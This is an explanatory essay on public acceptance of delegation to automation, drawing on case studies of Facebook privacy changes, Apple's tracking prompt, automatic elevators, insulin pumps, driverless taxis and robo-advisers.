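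Facebook's Beacon, launched in November 2007, showed users' activity on other companies' websites to their friends. Friends could learn what Christmas presents someone had bought from Overstock, or which film they had booked to see. A small warning appeared in a corner of the browser and vanished after about 20 seconds, and Facebook then assumed consent, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook to end Beacon tracking tool in settlement* (2009). More than 50,000 users signed a petition against Beacon, as Boulton (2007) reported in *Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon*.

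Within about a month, Facebook required users to approve each item and then let them turn Beacon off. In Facebook's *Announcement* (2007), Zuckerberg admitted that Beacon had originally shared an item if someone forgot to decline. Facebook agreed to close the service in 2009 as part of a $9.5 million settlement, which an appeals court upheld in *Lane, et al v. Facebook, Inc., et al* (2012).

| | News Feed | Beacon |
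|---|---|---|
| What friends saw | Changes to Facebook profiles | Purchases and other activity on outside websites |
| Who supplied the information | Mostly the user | The outside company |
| Protest | Over 745,000 joined one group | Over 50,000 signed a petition |
| Facebook's response | Let users hide some events | Required approval, then added an off switch |
| Outcome | Over 1.5 billion daily users by 2016 | Closed after a lawsuit |

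The protest against News Feed was about 15 times larger than the one against Beacon, yet News Feed was the one that lasted, so protest size was a poor guide to the outcome. Usefulness probably mattered more. News Feed saved people work they were already doing, while Beacon did little for most of them except publicize their purchases. After the first few weeks, Beacon also needed users' explicit approval, and it never caught on. Facebook never asked users to opt in to News Feed, so nobody knows how many would have chosen it in 2006.

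### Seven years of Facebook profiles

*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) tracked what people did about their privacy on 5,076 profiles in Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network from 2005 to 2011. Most of the profiles belonged to people who were undergraduates at the start. The researchers viewed the profiles about once a year from an account with no friends, so they saw what a stranger in the same network could see.

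| Visible to strangers in the network | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Date of birth | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Phone number | 34% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Over four years, these Facebook users shared less and less personal information with strangers, although the default setting was to share with the whole network. Some may have deleted information instead of hiding it, but surveys from the period also found more users choosing protective settings.

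Then several items became more public again. In December 2009 Facebook redesigned its privacy settings. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, later alleged that the company had not told users that the new set-up process would override some of their existing restrictions. In April 2010 Facebook began turning hometowns, schools and interests from plain text into links to public pages. The screen that introduced the change offered "Link All" and "Ask Me Later", with a less prominent option to choose pages individually and no option to refuse all the links.

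The items that rebounded were nearly the same ones that Facebook had turned into links. Dates of birth and political affiliations, which it had not converted, became even less visible. This is strong evidence that the new screens caused the reversal, because a general loss of interest in privacy should have made those items more visible too. By May 2011, most of the items that rebounded were still more visible than in 2009.

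The long decline before that is harder to explain. These people were leaving university and looking for jobs, which gave them new reasons to hide things from strangers. But researchers also found public disclosure falling among Facebook users in New York, so leaving university can't be the whole explanation.

While the Carnegie Mellon users were hiding information from strangers, they were probably sharing more with friends. By 2012 a Facebook profile had more than three times as many fields as in 2005. People posted status updates, sometimes several times a day, and friends could tag them in photos or at a location. Facebook said in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling every year. Stutzman and colleagues infer from such evidence that private disclosure rose, but they could not measure it in their panel.

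Facebook received whatever users shared with their friends. Advertisers could target people using private profile fields without seeing them. Third-party apps could request more direct access, and an app that one person installed could read parts of her friends' profiles. A team that studied over 9,000 popular apps counted about 138 million permissions for users' birthdays. By 2011, 87% of the Carnegie Mellon panel did not show their birthdays to strangers.

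Stutzman and colleagues call Facebook, its apps and its advertisers "silent listeners". Facebook's settings mainly helped people manage which other users could see their information, and may have distracted them from the silent listeners who also received it.

### More control, more disclosure

*Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2012) tested whether people reveal more when they feel in control. In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions for the supposed launch of a campus networking site and could skip any question. The researchers told about half the students that the site would publish every profile, and the rest that it would publish a randomly chosen half. The second group ran half the risk of exposure, yet answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

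Random publication also halves the benefit of answering, so students in the second group might have made less effort, but their answers to open-ended questions were about as long as the other group's. A more serious objection is that the experiment varied whether publication was certain, which is not quite the same as varying students' control over it. But in a follow-up with 200 students, those facing uncertain publication reported feeling less in control.

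The third experiment varied control more directly. Researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and drug use, for possible publication in a research bulletin. In one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer, while the others had to tick a box to give permission. Students in every group could keep their answers private, but those with boxes disclosed more, especially if they had a separate box for each question. Every student who had a single box for all the answers ticked it. Some of these students could also choose whether to publish their sex, age and country of birth, which would make them easier to identify, and all of them chose to.

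The samples were small and the students had little at stake. Catherine Tucker (2014) found a related effect on a working social network. Halfway through an advertising experiment, the network gave users more control over their personal information. Advertisers used the data as before, but users became nearly twice as likely to click on ads whose text drew on information they had posted. Ads with the same kind of targeting but generic text did no better than before, so users had not simply become more interested in ads overall.

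A similar effect could occur with delegation. An off switch might make someone comfortable giving an AI agent access to her email, even though switching the agent off would not retrieve information it had already shared.

### What happened when Apple made apps ask

Facebook's redesign made information more public by default, whereas Apple made a default more private in April 2021. Until then, an app could read an iPhone's advertising identifier, which companies use to link a person's activity across apps, unless the user had blocked this in the phone's settings. Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy required each app to ask permission first. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, describe the policy as effectively a move from opt-out to opt-in.

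Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the result with data from a company that helps advertisers bid for space in apps. The trackable share of US ad traffic fell from 73% to 18% on Apple devices and stayed at about 94% on Android phones, which had no such change. Tracking on Apple devices fell in all 19 countries studied.

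The US figure depends on several steps, because Apple doesn't let apps track children and some apps never ask:

trackable share = adults × tracking requests not blocked in settings × asked by the app × agreed

On 31 March 2022 this came to 0.93 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17. A year earlier only the first two terms mattered, and their product was 0.93 × 0.79 ≈ 0.73.

Most people who saw the question said no, so the high rate before the change must have included many who would have refused if asked. The share who blocked tracking in their settings also rose, from 21% to 46%, even though they could have refused each app separately. Kraft and colleagues suggest that repeated requests may have annoyed people into blocking them all. The policy therefore reversed a default and also made people notice the tracking and answer a question about it.

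These are shares of ads rather than of people, so heavy app users count for more. One of the researchers runs an advertising technology company, which has an interest in the study's other main result, an estimated 21% fall in US publishers' ad revenue from Apple users. But a conflict of interest is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the tracking rate.

The wording of the question matters too. Apple makes other companies ask for permission to "track" users, but uses friendlier language about personalised ads in its own requests. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed the two styles to 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain. Most refused either way, but 25% said they would accept the friendlier version, compared with 13% for the tracking request. The tracking request also made people 9 percentage points more likely to think,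 wrongly, that the app would get their location. Two of the researchers work for Meta, which Apple's policy hurt, and participants only reported what they would choose.

More recent opt-in rates look much higher. IT Brief UK reports 2025 figures of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany from AppsFlyer, which sells advertising measurement. These rates may count only people who saw a request, which would leave out everyone who had blocked requests altogether. In that case, the closest US figure from 2022 is 36%, not 17%, and the rise, if real, is smaller than it first appears.

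### Indifferent, resigned or steered

The gap between what people say about privacy and what they do may exist because they care less than they claim. *Privacy concerns and information disclosure*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and colleagues, describes a 2001 online shopping experiment in which even the most worried participants revealed a lot about themselves, whether or not it was relevant to the product. The News Feed protesters who stayed on Facebook also fit this explanation. But it doesn't account for the Carnegie Mellon users, who spent years hiding information from strangers, or the iPhone users who refused tracking. People seem to care enough to tap a button or change a setting, but seldom enough to leave a site where their friends are.

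Others may share because they think companies will get their data anyway. Usage figures don't distinguish these resigned people from indifferent ones. Apple's prompt helps to tell them apart, because only resigned people have a reason to refuse once refusal seems likely to work. People also have to know about the tracking to be resigned to it, and many apparently did not know. In a survey reported by Nieman Lab (2021), 61% said they would not expect Facebook to track people's use of apps it doesn't own.

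Design best explains the sudden shifts, since the rebound in public profiles and the fall in tracking both followed changes to the interface. It explains less of the decline in public disclosure from 2005 to 2009, when users were moving away from default settings that made their information public. Users could resist a default when they had time and could see who was looking, but only until Facebook changed the settings again. They had no similar way to see who was tracking them across apps.

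### Telling a chatbot

A chatbot conversation has a different audience from a social media post. Someone who describes a health problem to a chatbot may feel unobserved because no friends or classmates are reading. But the company that runs the chatbot receives every word, so the habit of hiding things from strangers does little to protect her.

People can share more than they intend even when they have to opt in. In 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box to let search engines find it. Highly personal conversations then appeared in Google results. OpenAI removed the option that summer, saying it had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

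## Elevators, insulin pumps and taxis that run without an operator

Many people use automatic elevators, insulin pumps and driverless taxis, even though a mistake by any of them can kill someone within minutes. People therefore don't delegate only the decisions where a mistake would do little harm. But large buildings kept their elevator operators for half a century after automatic elevators went on sale, and about a third of the early users of one automatic insulin pump switched the automation off.

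### The popular history of the elevator

The first automatic elevators ran on electrical switches rather than software, but they took over a job that people had trusted only to a trained operator. In the popular account, which Henn told on American public radio in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, inventors had a driverless elevator by 1900, but the public refused to ride in it. People stepped in, saw no operator and walked out. In 1945, New York's operators went on strike, which kept a million and a half office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, and manufacturers won riders over with a soothing recorded voice, a big red stop button and advertisements showing children and grandmothers in the cars. Henn said Google, which was then developing a driverless car, did not want to repeat the 50-year delay.

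Henn's main source was Lee Gray, a historian of architecture. Gray's own articles for the trade magazine Elevator World give a more complicated history.

In 1897 John Ihlder, an engineer at the manufacturer Otis, applied for a patent on a car that a passenger could send to any floor by pressing one button. Opening a door broke the circuit and kept the car from moving. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* reproduces a brochure from January 1902, more than 40 years before the strike, in which Otis offered this system for private homes. The brochure promised that a child could operate the car "with entire safety". One drawing showed a small girl on tiptoe reaching for a button, and another showed a stop button.

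People also rode in these cars. The company history *Otis Elevator Company, Inc* reports that by the Second World War, push-button elevators had been common for many years in apartment houses, private homes and small office buildings. Some early riders may well have walked out, but there was no general refusal to ride that lasted until 1945.

### Why large offices waited

Early automatic elevators could not have handled the traffic in a busy office tower. According to Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the car answered only one call at a time and stopped level with the floor reliably only at low speeds.

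A hypothetical example shows how much the second limitation mattered. Suppose a tower has four elevators, and each takes a minute to carry one person or group and return. In the 15 minutes before work starts, they can carry 60 people or groups. If operators instead collect 15 people at a time and each round trip takes three minutes, the same elevators can carry 300 people.

Otis engineers solved much of this problem in the 1920s with a system that remembered several calls and picked up everyone going the same way. They designed one version for operators and one for passengers to run themselves. The passenger-run version still had hand-operated doors, and building owners seldom used it where traffic was heavy. Gray suggests that engineers may have thought the powered doors of the time unsafe without an operator. Some buildings compromised with "dual control", under which an operator ran the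 car at rush hour and passengers ran it at quiet times.

About 17,000 elevator operators went on strike in New York in 1920, and owners kept hiring operators afterwards. When operators struck again in 1945, a replacement for them was much closer. That strike ended in arbitration, which both sides had accepted by the fifth day, as the Timaru Herald's *LIFT WORKERS’ STRIKE* (1945) reported. Otis introduced an electronic system for commercial buildings in 1948 and a version that needed no attendant in 1950. The 1945 strike may have made owners more eager to buy automatic elevators, but few suitable ones were available for the next five years.

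Even some people in the industry doubted that the new system would work. In a 1950 patent application, Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, argued that operatorless elevators were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. His plan, described in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, was to move the operator to a ground-floor console, where she would watch passengers on closed-circuit television, ask which floor they wanted and press the button for them. He didn't argue that passengers would be too frightened to ride without an operator.

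### Nervous tenants and expensive operators

The evidence of public reluctance is better for the 1950s. In 1954 the New Yorker wrote that the public "remains leery of" self-service elevators, in an article quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. Most elevators going into New York's big new buildings were designed to run automatically, but owners planned to keep operators in them until tenants were brave enough to push the buttons themselves. Westinghouse had just introduced a recorded voice to help, and Otis followed in 1955.

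Office workers seem to have adapted within a few years. John Persohn, an Otis employee writing a master's thesis, watched elevators in a Houston insurance building on 15 days in 1956 and 1957, about four years after the building opened. He found riders "well acquainted" with the automatic cars, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Passenger Transfer Time Study*. He estimated that they took about a third as long to get out at upper floors as engineers assumed for cars with attendants. Their speed shows that they had learned to use the elevators, but they worked upstairs and earned extra holiday for arriving on time, so it can't show that they would have chosen them.

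The owners had a large financial incentive to switch. In the 1920s, running two elevators day and night took four operators and cost about $4,000 a year. By the 1950s Otis was projecting savings of $7,000 a year for each car. Otis had an interest in a high figure, but the Empire State Building's plans support it. In 1963 the management expected to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. That implies savings of at least

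$2,000,000 ÷ (58 × 5) ≈ $6,900 per elevator per year

Choosing automatic elevators was even easier in a new building, because an early Otis system for busy offices cost only 2½% more to install than operator-run cars, according to Time's *GOODS & SERVICES*. If an ordinary car had cost $50,000, the extra $1,250 would have paid for itself in a little over two months.

New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to their union's president in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). Without an operator in the car, some young women worried about being trapped with a stranger, so they would not enter an empty elevator and waited until about half a dozen other people were inside. Some landlords responded by installing cameras.

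Labour costs and a system that could handle crowds explain when elevator operators were removed better than a sudden gain in public confidence does. Safety features were necessary, but they had existed for decades. Landlords decided when the operator left, and people who worked on high floors had little choice but to ride. There seems to be no count of how many people refused to ride without an operator, so the "leery" public the New Yorker described could have been a small minority or most of the city.

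### How an insulin pump sets the dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and must supply it themselves. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much can cause a seizure or unconsciousness within hours, and sometimes death. Choosing a dose is therefore dangerous whether an automated pump does it or a person calculates it by hand and then goes to sleep.

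A sensor under the skin estimates the sugar level every five minutes. Software forecasts where the level is heading and raises, reduces or stops the flow of insulin. It repeats this with each reading, so it can correct an earlier forecast that was wrong.

Control-IQ, a system that the American company Tandem launched in 2020, looks 30 minutes ahead. On its ordinary setting it reduces insulin if it forecasts a level below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), stops it below 70 and increases it above 160. If the forecast is above 180, the pump can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour:

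extra dose = 0.6 × (forecast − 110) ÷ fall in sugar level per unit of insulin

For a user whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL with each unit, a forecast of 230 leads to a dose of 0.6 × 120 ÷ 40 = 1.8 units. This is 40% less than the full correction of 3 units, which leaves a margin in case the forecast is wrong, because insulin can't be removed once it is in the body.

Doctors call these insulin pump systems hybrid because users still have to enter their meals. Users can also switch back to manual mode whenever they like. In the terms used for flight bookings, they have given standing permission and kept an override.

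### The first automatic pump and its alarms

The first hybrid closed-loop insulin system on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016. In its main trial, reported in *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues, 2016), 124 people kept it in automatic mode 87% of the time over three months. The share of the day their blood glucose was in the target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, rose from 67% to 72%.

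Ordinary patients were more likely to give up automatic mode. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started using the 670G. After a year, 26 of them (33%) had stopped using it in automatic mode.

| Main reason for stopping | People |
|---|---|
| Problems with the sensor | 16 |
| Difficulty getting supplies | 3 |
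| Fear of low blood sugar | 3 |
| Preferred injections | 2 |
| Sport | 2 |

Fear of the most immediate danger accounted for only three of the 26. The numbers are small, but a Colorado clinic had a similar experience with 92 children and young adults. In *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020) report that 28 of them gave up automatic mode within six months. They complained most about calibrating the sensor, the number of alarms and the time it took to keep the system working. Those who started with poorer blood sugar control had the most to gain but were more likely to stop.

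The 670G required a lot of work from its users. They had to prick a finger at least twice a day to calibrate the sensor. If their blood sugar stayed very high, or the pump had delivered insulin at its maximum rate for too long, the system left automatic mode and often required another finger prick before it would resume. Users therefore had to take over when their blood sugar was hardest to control, possibly in the middle of the night.

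Safety alarms can be a nuisance even when they are fairly accurate, because the emergencies they detect are rare. Suppose a user's blood sugar falls dangerously low on 2 nights in 100, and her alarm catches both. If it also goes off on 10 of the other 98 nights, 10 of the 12 alarms that wake her are false. Making the alarm more sensitive may catch slightly more emergencies but lead more people to switch the system off and lose its protection.

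### Later pumps that people kept on

Newer systems needed less attention from users. Control-IQ used a sensor that did not require routine finger pricks, and it returned control to them less often. In the *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a sensor and a pump without this automation. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

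| System | People | Setting | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | 124 | Three-month trial | 87% |
| MiniMed 670G | 92 | Colorado clinic | 66% in the first month, 51% in the sixth |
| Control-IQ | 112 | Six-month trial | 90% |
| Control-IQ | 191 | The same Colorado clinic | About 86% at six months |
| Control-IQ | 9,451 | Customers with a year of data | 94% |

The two trials show almost no difference between the systems, but in the clinic the newer pump spent far more of the time in automatic mode. People in trials have staff to call and a commitment to finish, so they may put up with alarms that they would not tolerate at home. The 94% calculated in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) is less informative about people giving up, because anyone who abandoned the pump early would not have had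 a year of data.

The two groups at the Colorado clinic started at different times and may have differed in other ways, and the newer system also dosed better. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from fewer interruptions, but patients' complaints about the 670G suggest that a large part did. The danger of a wrong dose was about the same with both pumps, so that danger can't explain why people kept one on more than the other.

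### Fear of driverless taxis and demand for rides

Surveys suggest that most Americans do not want to ride in a driverless car. In the American Automobile Association's 2025 survey, 61% of US drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. The share who were afraid rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, in response to news that a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

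Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, went from about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 to 100,000 in August 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week.

These figures are consistent. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so the 13% who would trust a driverless car are about 31 million people. Half a million riders taking one trip a week each would account for all of Waymo's current trips. The company could grow many times over without persuading anyone who is afraid. For now, the number of cars and cities probably limits its rides more than public opinion does.

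Riders also seem willing to pay extra. In spring 2025, Obi, an app that compares taxi prices, collected quotes in San Francisco that averaged $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Some customers were no doubt paying for the novelty, but others like having the car to themselves, much as the New Yorker's writer had felt about elevators.

The market research firm J.D. Power has found much more confidence in driverless technology among people who have ridden in a driverless taxi than among the general public. This gap could arise without a ride changing anyone's mind, if people who are already comfortable with the technology are more likely to try it. Suppose that 300 people in a city of 1,000 are comfortable with the idea and 700 are afraid. If half of the comfortable people and 5% of the fearful ones try a ride, 150 of the 185 riders, or about 81%, were already comfortable,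 compared with 30% of the city.

| | Comfortable | Afraid | Share comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| Have not ridden | 150 | 665 | 18% |

Riders in this invented city are more than four times as likely to be comfortable as non-riders, although the rides had no effect on anyone. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they ride, and preferably offer free rides to a random selection of them. Riding probably reassures some people, since an uneventful trip is direct evidence that the car can drive, though it is very little evidence about rare crashes.

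### Crash records and the freeway pause

Only a very large number of trips can show how safe the cars are. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself and had to estimate how often people would have crashed on similar roads, but even a fairly big error in that estimate would not eliminate a gap that large.

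The record is less informative about deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average human driving would lead to about three deaths over the distance the fleet has driven. With numbers that small, chance alone could make a fleet look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

Driverless cars with a good average safety record can still make alarming mistakes. In November 2026 several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. On 11 November the state barred its driverless cars from freeways. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet,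 according to the motoring site Carscoops.

The pause reduced how much driving people could delegate to software, although no passenger had refused a ride. Waymo's rival Cruise faced a similar but more severe setback in 2023. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco, and the car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Waymo's rides increased tenfold between 2023 and August 2024, so the accident did not put enough people off driverless taxis in general to matter.

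### How danger changes the decision

People handed control to these machines despite the danger, but the danger raised the amount of proof needed before the machines went into use. Most of that proof went to institutions. In 1902 a committee of the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, tried an Otis elevator in every combination of uses its members could think of before recommending it for a medal. Regulators required trials of insulin pumps and issued permits for driverless taxis. A passenger can't run such tests herself, so she relies on someone else having done it. Her willingness to get in may reflect trust in the regulator as much as in the machine.

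Danger can also be a reason to delegate, because doing without software is risky too. A person with diabetes faces a risk every night whether or not software sets her dose, a taxi driver may be tired, and human elevator operators sometimes misjudged the floor or closed the door on someone. The relevant question is how much safer or more dangerous the software is than the alternative.

The override that people want seems to depend on how much control they had before. A stop button gave elevator passengers more direct control than they had when an operator drove the car. A Waymo passenger, like a passenger in a taxi with a driver, can ask to pull over but can't steer. Insulin pump users gave up the most control because they had been setting every dose themselves, and they kept a full manual mode, which many used. An AI agent may therefore meet less resistance when it takes over a choice from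 a professional than when it takes over one people are used to making themselves, though three cases are too few to establish this.

Everyday effort could matter more than danger to people who already use the machine. Users of the 670G had to prick their fingers and get up at night, and they noticed these demands far more often than they noticed a harm the pump had prevented. But the pump studies included only people who had agreed to try one, so the discontinuation rates leave out anyone who was too frightened to start. Waymo's ride counts similarly leave out most of the drivers who told the Automobile Association they were afraid. Danger may therefore deter many people from starting even if it seldom makes users stop.

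## Automated investing and voice shopping

Lists of technologies that people accepted leave out products that hardly anyone took up, just as counts of pump users leave out people who never started. This selection bias can make a useless predictor look important. Suppose companies launch 100 automated products, and 80 of them have an off switch.

| | Off switch | No off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used after ten years | 16 | 4 |
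| Little used or closed | 64 | 16 |

A fifth of products succeeded, whether or not they had an off switch. Because 80% of the 20 successes and 80% of the failures had one, someone who studied only the successes might wrongly conclude that people insist on an off switch.

Robo-advisers and voice shopping both required people to opt in, and both grew far less than some forecasters expected. People remember them partly because the forecasts were so high, and products that failed without a famous forecast are harder to find, so these two are not a random sample of disappointing products.

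### What a robo-adviser decides

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses software to invest a customer's money. An institution's trading algorithm usually carries out an order that someone else has chosen, but a robo-adviser also chooses what to buy. The customer typically answers questions about her goals and how much she could bear to lose, and the software assigns her a portfolio. These portfolios usually combine cheap funds that track a market index and are offered at different levels of risk, according to Morningstar's *2023 Robo-Advisor Landscape* (2023).

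The software then keeps the mix on target. If a customer's target is 60% shares and 40% bonds, and her shares grow from $6,000 to $7,200 while her bonds stay at $4,000, the software sells $480 of shares and buys bonds to restore the mix. To reduce the customer's tax, a few services also sell investments that have lost value (Morningstar, *The Best Robo-Advisors of 2025*, 2025). The customer doesn't approve each trade. She has given standing permission, which she can withdraw by moving her money.

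### Forecasts and assets

In 2015 the consultancy A.T. Kearney asked 4,000 Americans how willing they were to use robo-advisers. It concluded that the services could manage $2.2 trillion by 2020, about half of it from traditional advisers and half from uninvested cash, according to Wealth Professional. The research firm Cerulli Associates estimated that robo-advisers then managed $18.7 billion and forecast growth to only $489 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015).

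| Figure | Assets |
|---|---|
| A.T. Kearney's forecast for the US in 2020 | $2.2 trillion |
| Cerulli's forecast for the US in 2020 | $489 billion |
| US total reported in February 2020 | A little over $220 billion |
| Statista's worldwide total for 2019 | $980.5 billion |

The third figure comes from The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020), which put US assets at just over a tenth of the $2.2 trillion forecast. That comparison is slightly unfair because 2020 had barely begun. KPMG's (2016) year-by-year version of the forecast had $1.5 trillion for 2019, and the actual total was about 15% of that.

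Statista, a data company, counted far more assets. InvestmentNews reported that about three quarters of robo-advisers' assets were in the United States, which would make the American part of Statista's total roughly $735 billion. The gap probably comes from different definitions, such as whether to count services that combine software with human advisers, because it is too large for timing to explain. By Statista's figures, the industry had already passed Cerulli's forecast but held only half the assets that A.T. Kearney's forecast implied by then. Even the lowest count implies that assets grew nearly twelvefold in a little over four years, if it covers the same kinds of firm as Cerulli's starting figure. The industry's growth was disappointing mainly in comparison with a forecast based on people's stated willingness to use robo-advisers.

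Matthias Memminger, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told The Globe and Mail that few people would make the "leap of faith" of trusting an algorithm. But the newspaper also noted that automated investing services were aimed at millennials, who had little to invest. If the average account held $20,000, the services would need 110 million customers to reach $2.2 trillion, not far short of the number of American households. An industry can therefore attract many customers and still manage a small share of the nation's savings.

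### Closures and human advisers

Small accounts also make it hard to earn a profit. Vanguard, a large fund company, charged about 0.20% a year for its Digital Advisor, according to InvestmentNews' *Despite the hype, future of advice is hybrid*. That is $40 a year on a $20,000 account, and one long customer support call could cost that much.

Morningstar (2025) reports that JPMorgan closed its robo-adviser late in 2023 and that Betterment, an independent robo-adviser, bought the platform of Goldman Sachs's Marcus Invest in April 2024. According to The Wealth Advisor, JPMorgan said the business had not reached enough scale or become profitable for many firms, including itself. In December 2025 Charles Schwab announced that it would end a service that cost $300 up front and $30 a month. UBS and U.S. Bank had also pulled back.

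Josh Brown, who runs a firm of human advisers, said in InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025), "The war is over. Human advisors won." But the service Schwab was closing also included human advisers. These exits show that several large firms could not make enough money from robo-advice, but they don't show that customers had lost faith in the software. Reviews of the robo-advisers on sale in 2025, such as Morningstar's, also have selection bias because they leave out those that had already closed.

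Many of the surviving automated investing services employ human advisers. Quartz reported that Betterment, which began as an all-software service, added human advisers for premium customers in 2017, while its rival Wealthfront bet that millennials would rather use an app. Kiplinger's *Robo Advisers Get the Human Touch* lists several banks and brokers that also added advisers. By 2017 Vanguard's service, which combined software with human advisers, had by far the most assets, but most of that money came from existing Vanguard customers. They did not have to trust a new company or move their savings to one, so the human advisers may not fully explain the service's size.

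In a Vanguard survey, 88% of customers with robo-advisers said they would consider hiring a human adviser. They did not commit to paying for one, and Vanguard sells both kinds of advice. In another survey, which Vanguard described in 2021, investors wanted software for some tasks and a person for others, and younger and older investors largely agreed on which. This fits services that combine software with human advisers better than Wealthfront's bet on one generation.

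### Target-date funds

A target-date fund also sets the mix of shares and bonds. The saver or her employer picks a fund named after the year she expects to retire, and the fund moves from shares towards bonds as that year approaches. She gives up much the same decision as a robo-adviser's customer, but she delegates it more to a fund company's schedule than to a program that studies her circumstances.

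Americans mostly hold these funds in 401(k) plans, workplace accounts that employees and often their employers pay into. Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026), which covers 4.6 million workplace accounts, reports that 61% of savers had everything in a single target-date fund in 2025, up from 2% in 2005. The change affected how much risk people took. Savers under 25 held an average of 57% of their accounts in shares in 2005 and 90% in 2025.

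Employers made this happen largely by enrolling staff automatically. Jeffrey Clark, who heads Vanguard's research on these plans, credits automatic enrolment with transforming the use of target-date funds, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Vanguard Finds Most DC Participants Invest in One Fund*.

The classic study of automatic enrolment, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2000), predates the boom in target-date funds. It examined a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) rules in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a very cautious investment, unless they opted out. They could change the amount or the fund at any time.

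| Employees with 3 to 15 months' service | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Average contribution of those taking part | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |

Of the employees the company enrolled automatically, 61% stayed in the plan and kept both the 3% contribution rate and the money market fund. Only about 1% of earlier recruits had chosen that combination. Some of the 61% would otherwise have saved more. Madrian and Shea calculated that about 53% of new employees would have been contributing 3% if automatic enrolment had only added people who would not have joined on their own. The actual figure was 65%.

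Average contributions across all employees, including those who saved nothing, rose from about 2.7% of pay (0.37 × 7.4) to 3.8% (0.86 × 4.4), a much smaller change than the jump in participation suggests. Madrian and Shea attribute the inertia partly to procrastination and partly to employees seeing the default as advice from the company.

### How much of the gap the default explains

Madrian and Shea's comparison isolates the effect of the default well, because the employer, the investments and the rules for matching contributions stayed the same. The company also let new staff join sooner, but earlier recruits who gained the same right without automatic enrolment joined at almost the same rate as those hired before them (49.4% against 48.7%).

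Target-date funds and robo-advisers are much harder to compare directly. A robo-adviser's customer has to find a company, open an account and send it money. An employee's contribution to a target-date fund comes out of her pay before she sees it, usually with a tax advantage. Her employer has chosen the fund and often contributes money too. Robo-advisers also generally charge a fee on top of the cost of the funds.

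Vanguard's records allow a closer comparison within workplace plans. Many plans offer managed accounts, in which an advice service chooses each saver's investments. These accounts are rarely the default and usually cost extra. In 2025, only 9% of savers with access to a managed account used one, while 84% of those with access to target-date funds had at least some money in them. The employer and the type of account can't explain that gap, though the extra fee might explain some of it.

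Automatic enrolment makes less difference to the share of people holding a single target-date fund among savers than among all eligible employees. In plans with automatic enrolment, 65% of savers hold a single target-date fund, compared with 53% in plans that people must join themselves. But 94% of eligible employees take part in the first kind of plan and only 64% in the second, so about 61% and 34% of all eligible employees hold a single target-date fund.

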